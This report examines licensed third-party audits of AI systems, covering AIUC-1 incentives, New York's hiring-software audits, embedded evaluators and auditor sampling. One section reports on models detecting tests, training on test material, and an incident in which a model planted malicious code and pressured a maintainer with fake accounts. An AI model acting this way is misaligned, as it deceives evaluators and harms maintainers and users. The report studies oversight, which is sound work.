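Accounts differ on who accredits these firms. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous page on ai-era.pages.dev, treats ANAB as the accreditor. Zeltser and Mindgard say that AIUC accredits the firms itself, which fits the firms' own statements better. Schellman's announcement mentions ANAB only in connection with ISO/IEC 42001 and calls Schellman an "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. BSI also lists its accreditations from ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch accreditor RvA only under ISO/IEC 42001. Because the same firms audit to both standards, readers could easily assume that accreditation for one covers the other.

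AIUC uses some of an accreditor's methods. For instance, Sensiba had to complete a witnessed audit before it received full approval. But accreditors of ISO 9001 certifiers are regularly, if imperfectly, evaluated by their peers, and there is no sign that any outside body evaluates AIUC in the same way.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the accounting body that owns SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering, still a pilot, combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The two organisations are extending SOC 2 to AI while the questions raised by the Delve case remain open.

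### Would a bad audit cost AIUC money?

AIUC earns fees from the companies it certifies and can earn more by arranging their insurance. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman thinks combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

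AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Rune Kvist argues in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that a rating agency such as Moody's lost little directly when its ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC would suffer if certified agents caused large losses. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC.

The argument has some merit, because insurers learn about failures from claims, while ordinary buyers may never hear about them. But AIUC doesn't pay the claims. Its other co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, explains that it is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for insurers. The insurers carry the risk and pay AIUC partly according to how profitable the policies are, so after large losses AIUC would earn much less, or nothing.

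How strict this makes AIUC depends on its share of the losses. Suppose a client pays $50,000 a year and will leave if AIUC refuses the certificate. The client's agent has a weakness with a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 million claim, an expected loss of $100,000. A company that bore the whole loss would refuse. But if AIUC loses only 20 cents of commission for each dollar of claims, its expected cost is $20,000, and it would make more money by certifying the client.

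Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. If such a claim carried a 5 per cent chance of destroying a business worth $50 million, it would add $50,000 to the expected cost, and refusing would again be the better choice. AIUC's commission terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

The incentive is also weaker when clients buy a certificate without insurance. AIUC treats the two as separate products, and Dattani thinks many low-risk uses of AI need testing but no insurance. If a certified but uninsured agent fails, AIUC may be embarrassed but loses no commission. Harm that never leads to a claim doesn't affect its commission either.

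Dattani says in the interview that AIUC worked closely with its smallest client, which had two or three employees, to put the required security measures in place and fix problems found in testing. This probably made the product safer, but it is another possible conflict of interest, because AIUC was then judging work it had helped with. ISO 9001 certifiers are not allowed to do this.

Founders of a new insurance scheme can reasonably cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a precedent, as Kvist does. But UL sold its tests to insurers who were demanding outside customers, and it earned no commission on their policies. AIUC could make its case much stronger by letting its insurers order back-checks of certified agents and publish how many fail.

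### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the first law to require bias audits of hiring software. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer using such software must have had it independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the software, but doesn't need a licence, and no accreditor checks the auditor's work.

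The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often

If the software recommends 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply. The audit doesn't cover discrimination by age or disability, or how well the software chooses employees.

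For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audit reports and 13 had published the notices to applicants that the law also requires. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software falls under it, and outsiders can't see how they use the software. The paper calls this "null compliance".

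Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable differences in hiring. Perhaps most hiring software treats groups fairly similarly. But an employer that received a bad result could also decide that the law didn't apply to it, or stop using the software, which would leave mostly good results public.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 provides better evidence on enforcement. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few applicants know that software rejected them, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

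Neither study repeated the auditors' calculations, so New York's experience is weak evidence about whether the audits were accurate. It is much stronger evidence that a law requiring audits can produce few visible ones when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them and the regulator rarely checks.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

The most detailed outside examinations of AI developers don't involve licensing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

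OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation examines an agreed subject and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR has been willing to contradict a company that gives it access. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its assessment, so readers cannot check some of METR's reasoning.

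Anthropic likened METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank. But a bank can't choose its examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably let the arrangement lapse. METR does have an advantage over a typical licensee, because it publishes under its own name and would itself bear the damage from a lenient report. A handful of specialists can study one developer in depth, but they couldn't examine thousands of companies that deploy agents.

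*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four assurance levels to describe how deep such an examination goes. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that would still work if the developer were trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leaders among them.

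Labels like these could help with a problem in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could give assessors months of access while another paid for a narrow review by a firm that had helped to design its safeguards, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's firm would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited auditors. But her objection doesn't depend on such rules, since a developer could instead disclose what its assessors saw and who paid them.

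### Proposals to license private verifiers

Some legislators want governments to license the private bodies that audit AI developers. In the usual proposal, the government sets safety goals, and the licensed "independent verification organisations" compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* links the idea to Gillian Hadfield's work on "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's on "private governance". Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster.

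The proposals have had mixed success:

- Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a pilot lasting several years. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them completely.
- California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits over harm, but it failed in the 2026 session.
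- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers.

The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these plans. Licensing doesn't remove that conflict of interest, and legal protection would make it worse. A false pass would then be worth more to the developer, and could also make it harder for people harmed by the system to win compensation.

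The essay proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers stand to lose their own capital if they underestimate the risk. This is a stronger incentive than AIUC's commission. Dattani also opposes giving developers too much protection from liability, though AIUC has a commercial interest in this position because companies that can't be sued need less insurance.

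Mandatory insurance would work best for losses that an insurer could pay. An insurer with $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Even Labenz, an AIUC investor, accepts that the market may be unable to insure the most extreme AI risks. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base prices. AIUC hopes that test results can fill that gap, but they will help set prices only if agents that do well in the tests later cause fewer losses.

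## What does this evidence predict for licensed AI audits, and which safeguards carry over?

Licensed AI audits are too new to have a track record, so forecasts must rely on older certification schemes. Car inspections, ISO 9001 and forest certification all suggest that some licensees will be lenient. They are less useful for predicting how lenient, because AI systems change faster than factories and are cheaper for a second auditor to test.

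### Four predictions

Clients will probably come to favour more lenient auditors. New York garages passed more cars when they had more rivals nearby, and Isman's estimates suggest that forest managers would pay extra for a lenient certifier. Few forests changed certifier, so AI clients may also look for a lenient auditor mainly before their first audit. The problem arises only when clients can choose among several licensees and buyers treat all their certificates as equal, which seems to be the case for ISO/IEC 42001. It should be smaller under AIUC-1, because AIUC itself tests the agent by attacking it and decides whether to grant the certificate. But the client still chooses the firm that collects the rest of the evidence, and Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that competition for repeat business could affect how thoroughly that firm checks.

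Fixed tests and documents will probably displace auditors' judgement, though the evidence for this is less direct. ISO 9001 companies did best on requirements that an auditor can check on paper, and forest auditors mostly asked for cheap corrections, but neither finding shows that audits became more mechanical over time. AI audits may also drift because their tests become outdated. An auditor who runs last year's list of attacks on an agent gathers evidence only about those attacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the AVERI paper on assurance levels, notes that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) adds that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Drift is most likely where the scheme owner checks only that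 licensees ran the required tests. AIUC's quarterly updates should slow it.

Fast packaged audits will probably produce more false passes than slower ones. The risk comes from a fixed price or deadline that leaves no time to follow up an odd result, not from speed itself, since software can run many tests in an hour. Some of the ISO 9001 clients that UNIDO visited seem to have had audits that were too short. The Delve files suggest how badly a packaged audit can fail when one vendor supplies most of an auditor's clients, though the accusations against Delve remain unproven. Nobody seems to have compared fast and slow SOC 2 audits of similar companies. The prediction also assumes that the scheme owner doesn't repeat any of the licensee's work.

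Firms distant from the method's owner may do worse, but this is the least certain of the four predictions. In UNIDO's visits, franchisees' clients had relatively poor results, and forest certifiers reported fewer violations far from their headquarters. In restaurants, though, the average gap between franchised and company-owned outlets was small. Geography should matter less for AI audits, because an auditor can test an agent in another country over the internet. Ownership could still matter just as much, since an independent licensee keeps its fees but shares any damage to the mark's reputation with everyone else who uses it.

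The confidence levels below are rough judgements for schemes that meet these conditions.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Clients drift towards easier auditors | About 80 per cent | Lenient licensees win no more new clients than strict ones, and clients that fail an audit are no more likely than others to change licensee |
| Fixed tests and documents displace judgement | About 65 per cent | For several years, new attacks written by outsiders find no more faults that the standard tests missed than they did at the start |
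| Fast packages produce more false passes | About 65 per cent | Random reruns find as many false passes after slow audits as after fast ones, for similar agents |
| Distant firms do worse | About 55 per cent | Random reruns find the same rate of false passes for independent licensees as for the owner's own staff |

### Agents that change and models that notice tests

The vendor of an AI agent can rewrite its instructions, connect it to a new tool or switch its underlying model in an afternoon, whereas a factory that passes a fire inspection will probably have the same exits a month later. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift" and warn that they can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. If each monthly update had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, an agent that was sound when certified would have a 14 per cent chance of acquiring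 at least one within three months and a 46 per cent chance within a year. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when the system changes materially, but acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what counts as a material change.

Developers can also train a model on tests they have already seen. The model may then pass those tests without being any safer in situations the tests don't cover.

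Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making AI evaluations proof against deception. An AI model might behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed it to.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. If you picked one record of each kind at random, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest 89 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best. The study asked the models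 directly, so it doesn't show how often they think about whether they are being tested when nobody asks, or change their behaviour as a result.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but other models, including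 some from other companies, gave similar results.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated. A clean result deserves less weight if the model could tell it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

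### Cheap reruns and searchable logs

AI audits are much easier to check than forest audits in one respect, because a second auditor can rerun the tests without travelling. ASI inspected only a small share of forest audits, while an AI scheme could plausibly retest every agent it certifies. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the second auditor should repeat each test several times before blaming the first auditor for a different result.

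Companies can also keep detailed logs of what their agents do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found four incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it missed some tests that had internet access. An outside auditor should be able to choose which logs to examine, since logs are only useful if the right ones are searched.

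Using AI to review the logs creates another difficulty. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that an AI auditor built on the same model as the client's system is likely to share its blind spots. If the client's own checks miss a fault with probability *a* and the auditor misses it with probability *b*, the chance that both miss it is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

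where *r* is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12 per cent. A scheme could reduce the overlap by requiring the auditor to use a different company's model, though models from different companies may still share some weaknesses.

### Small vendors and the largest developers

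The market for auditing small vendors of AI agents should resemble the ISO 9001 and SOC 2 markets. There could be thousands of clients, and losing any one of them would do a scheme owner little harm. Most of these vendors rent their underlying model from a larger company, so they can't easily train it to pass a test, but they can still adjust its instructions and filters to block known attacks. With so many similar clients, the scheme owner can compare licensees and spot the lenient ones.

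Cost is a bigger obstacle for small vendors. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for one of the most advanced AI systems. A ten-person company selling a booking agent needs something far cheaper. Desai similarly argues that a process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market.

The main danger in auditing the largest developers is that auditors depend on them for access and income. An auditor needs a developer's permission to see unreleased models, internal records and staff, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors may therefore feel pressure to avoid or soften critical findings. Rules in other fields often treat it as a concern when a firm receives 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from one client. An auditor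 that worked only for six equally large AI developers would receive about 17 per cent from each.

Some assessors depend less on developers than others. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that losing official relationships with developers would be a "bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. An assessor with other income can risk being blunt, though it may learn less if developers stop giving it access.

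Specialists are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated assessment organisations probably employed only a few hundred full-time staff to assess the most advanced AI. Licensing a standard package to hundreds of firms wouldn't solve the shortage, because the package would cover only what its designers already know how to test. A developer may also run several versions of a model, some only inside the company, and a licensee that examines the public version could miss a more dangerous one.

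A weakness in a model from one of the largest developers can also undermine the audits of small vendors that use it. If 300 certified agents use the same model and the standard attacks don't find its weakness, all 300 certificates could be false passes, even if every licensee worked carefully. Licensed audits of agents would therefore be more useful alongside a deeper examination of the few models that most agents depend on.

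### Fitting the safeguards to AI

| Safeguard | What an AI audit would need | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | A lottery among qualified firms, and terms of access that let any of them start work | Too few firms without ties to the client, or clients that leave for another scheme |
| Pooled payment | A levy that covers proper testing and doesn't depend on the result | A client that pays so much of the levy that it can threaten to bring down the pool |
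| Back-checks | Continuing access, a saved copy of the audited version and a withheld test set | Leaked tests, or models that behave better during tests |
| Central review | Full transcripts of the tests | Transcripts that the client or auditor left out |
| Published results for each auditor | A common scale for serious faults, and adjustments for the type of agent | Too few audits per firm, or firms that turn away risky clients |
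| Liability | Logs that show what went wrong, and auditors with enough insurance to pay | Harm that nobody discovers, or auditors that refuse the riskiest work |

Back-checks and central review should be the easiest safeguards to introduce, because a scheme owner can write them into its licences without changing who chooses or pays the auditor. Neither fully replaces assigning auditors and paying them from a pool, and the Gujarat experiment didn't test back-checks alone.

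A back-check should ideally test both the saved copy and the version now in use. If the saved copy fails, the first auditor probably missed something. If only the current version fails, the agent has probably changed since the audit. A small vendor may be unable to provide a working saved copy if the supplier of its underlying model has withdrawn the old version. The scheme would then have to back-check the agent within days of the audit.

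Withheld tests are hard to keep secret because an auditor's attacks on an agent normally appear in the vendor's logs. If a scheme used the same 1,000 attacks for 400 certificates a year, 400 companies would soon have copies. A scheme with a bank of 10,000 attacks could draw 200 at random for each audit, and would then use each attack only eight times a year on average. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments that stop the developer from watching the tests, but engineers have so far tried this technology only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that developers promise not to train on test material, and that auditors plant markers in it that could later reveal whether a model had trained on it.

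Checkers can make tests harder to recognise by using an ordinary customer account and realistic requests. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid deliberate attacks, so the certification contract should allow them. Otherwise the vendor might suspend the account during the back-check.

Assigning auditors would be much easier for small vendors than for the largest developers. A lottery among 20 qualified firms makes it very hard for a vendor to pick a lenient auditor, but it achieves little when there are only two firms and both depend on the developer. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would also shrink the pool of auditors, because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings.

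There is less agreement on how to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues list levies, insurers, regulators and business customers as possible funders, but recommend none of them because evidence is so scarce. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The largest developers would probably have to be legally required to pay, since a voluntary pool of six members could collapse if two left.

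Auditors should face real liability, but within limits. An auditor with $5 million can't compensate the victims of a $1 billion disaster, and may sensibly refuse to examine the systems most likely to cause one. A developer could also sue an auditor over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow recognised good practice, designed so that victims can still hold someone responsible. This protection shouldn't cover an auditor who signed off on a system without testing it.

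### Ten licensees and 400 certificates

Suppose an AI scheme has two large licensees that each issue 100 certificates a year and eight small ones that each issue 25, making 400 in total. The owner wants to know whether any licensee has a false-pass rate of 8 per cent, which would mean eight false passes a year at a large licensee and two at a small one. Suppose also that a rerun always detects a false pass.

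| Reruns in a year | Chance of catching a large licensee | Chance of catching a small licensee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of certificates | 58 per cent | 16 to 23 per cent |
| 19 per licensee | 83 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 31 at each large licensee | 95 per cent | Not applicable |

The 10 per cent sample takes 40 reruns, but only two or three fall on each small licensee, which will probably escape detection. For a 95 per cent chance of detection at every licensee, the owner needs 31 reruns at each large one and 19 at each small one, a total of 214, or more than half of all the certificates.

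Unreliable reruns make small licensees even harder to catch. If reruns detect only half of false passes, the owner needs 62 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of catching a large licensee. For a small licensee, rerunning all 25 certificates gives only a 75 per cent chance, because just two of them are false passes.

The owner could make fewer checks each year by combining several years of results. With perfect reruns, 29 checks spread over three years would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of a small licensee's six false passes. That is about ten checks a year instead of 19. But a firm that expects to be caught could close before the three years are up and return under a new name. If a rerun finds a false pass, the owner should rerun more of that firm's work before punishing it.

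If rerunning the tests on an AI agent costs $1,000, the scheme owner could retest all 400 agents for $400,000 instead of sampling, and add the cost to the price of each certificate. Small licensees could then no longer escape detection by chance. This works only for faults that automated tests can find. If an auditor accepted a weak emergency plan, another person would have to read the plan and talk to the staff, so the owner would still have to sample those cases.

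### More auditors without worse audits

Several proposals address the shortage of auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports that supporters of making it a profession think this could help. The interface think tank wants the EU's AI Office and member states to fund a market for outside assessment through grants and competitions. It also considers having governments do more testing themselves.

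Accountants are an obvious source of recruits because they know how to examine evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but most would need help to test an AI agent by attacking it or to interpret the results. Desai accepts that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are necessary, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of a system. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* raises the possibility of accountants evaluating AI systems, but notes that developers rarely grant the access this would need.

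Brundage and colleagues have the most detailed plan. They propose a basic qualification for auditors, with extra qualifications for specialities such as cybersecurity. Academic researchers could train for the basic qualification and earn money from audits, and people without it could still do limited technical work. A lead auditor would bring in specialists and take responsibility for the result. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, have a second auditor repeat some audits and withdraw credentials from bad firms. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they could gain from a larger market. However, Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding more audits than competent firms can deliver would encourage corner-cutting.

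Another approach is to make audits easier to do well. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues developed and began testing a process for outside auditors in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They argue that few existing methods cover both how a company builds a system and what the system does. A shared process could help new auditors avoid obvious omissions, but auditors could also come to treat it as a checklist if firms reward them for finishing quickly.

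The older evidence gives some support for training auditors. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, teams with better-trained members recorded more violations. Qualifications alone are less reassuring, since Gujarat's regulator recertified its audit teams every two years and many still filed false reports. A new AI scheme could test recruits by having them audit the same agents as experienced auditors, without seeing the experienced auditors' results. This would be far cheaper than sending two teams to a forest. The method's owner could then admit new firms only as they reached the required standard.

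### Is a cheap, imperfect audit better than none?

An audit that misses most faults can still prevent harm. If 100 of 1,000 agents have a serious fault and nobody else would check them, an audit quality of 0.4 stops 40 of them. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for their lowest assurance level, which relies heavily on the developer's own statements but still provides more evidence than self-assessment. Waiting for better audits also risks harm in the meantime, because companies are already using the agents. Isman's simulation of forest certification suggests that very strict audits could drive away so many clients that auditors would find and correct fewer faults overall.

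The case for audits is weaker if buyers rely on the certificate and check less themselves. Suppose that without a certificate, buyers would find half of the 100 faulty agents, leaving 50 in use. With a certificate, auditors stop 40, but buyers find only a tenth of the remaining 60. That leaves 54 in use, slightly more than with no audit. In this example, the audit reduces the number of faulty agents in use only if auditors stop more than about 44 per cent of them.

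A cheap audit is therefore most useful to buyers who couldn't have tested the agent themselves, such as a dentist's office buying a booking assistant. It is more dangerous for a hospital or bank that has its own security team and might cut back on testing because the vendor has a certificate. Clear labels could reduce this danger. A certificate labeled "200 automated attacks on version 3.1, no review of staff or procedures" is less likely to mislead than one labeled "safe AI".

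Whether an audit benefits the public also depends on the legal privileges that come with it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that granting a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.
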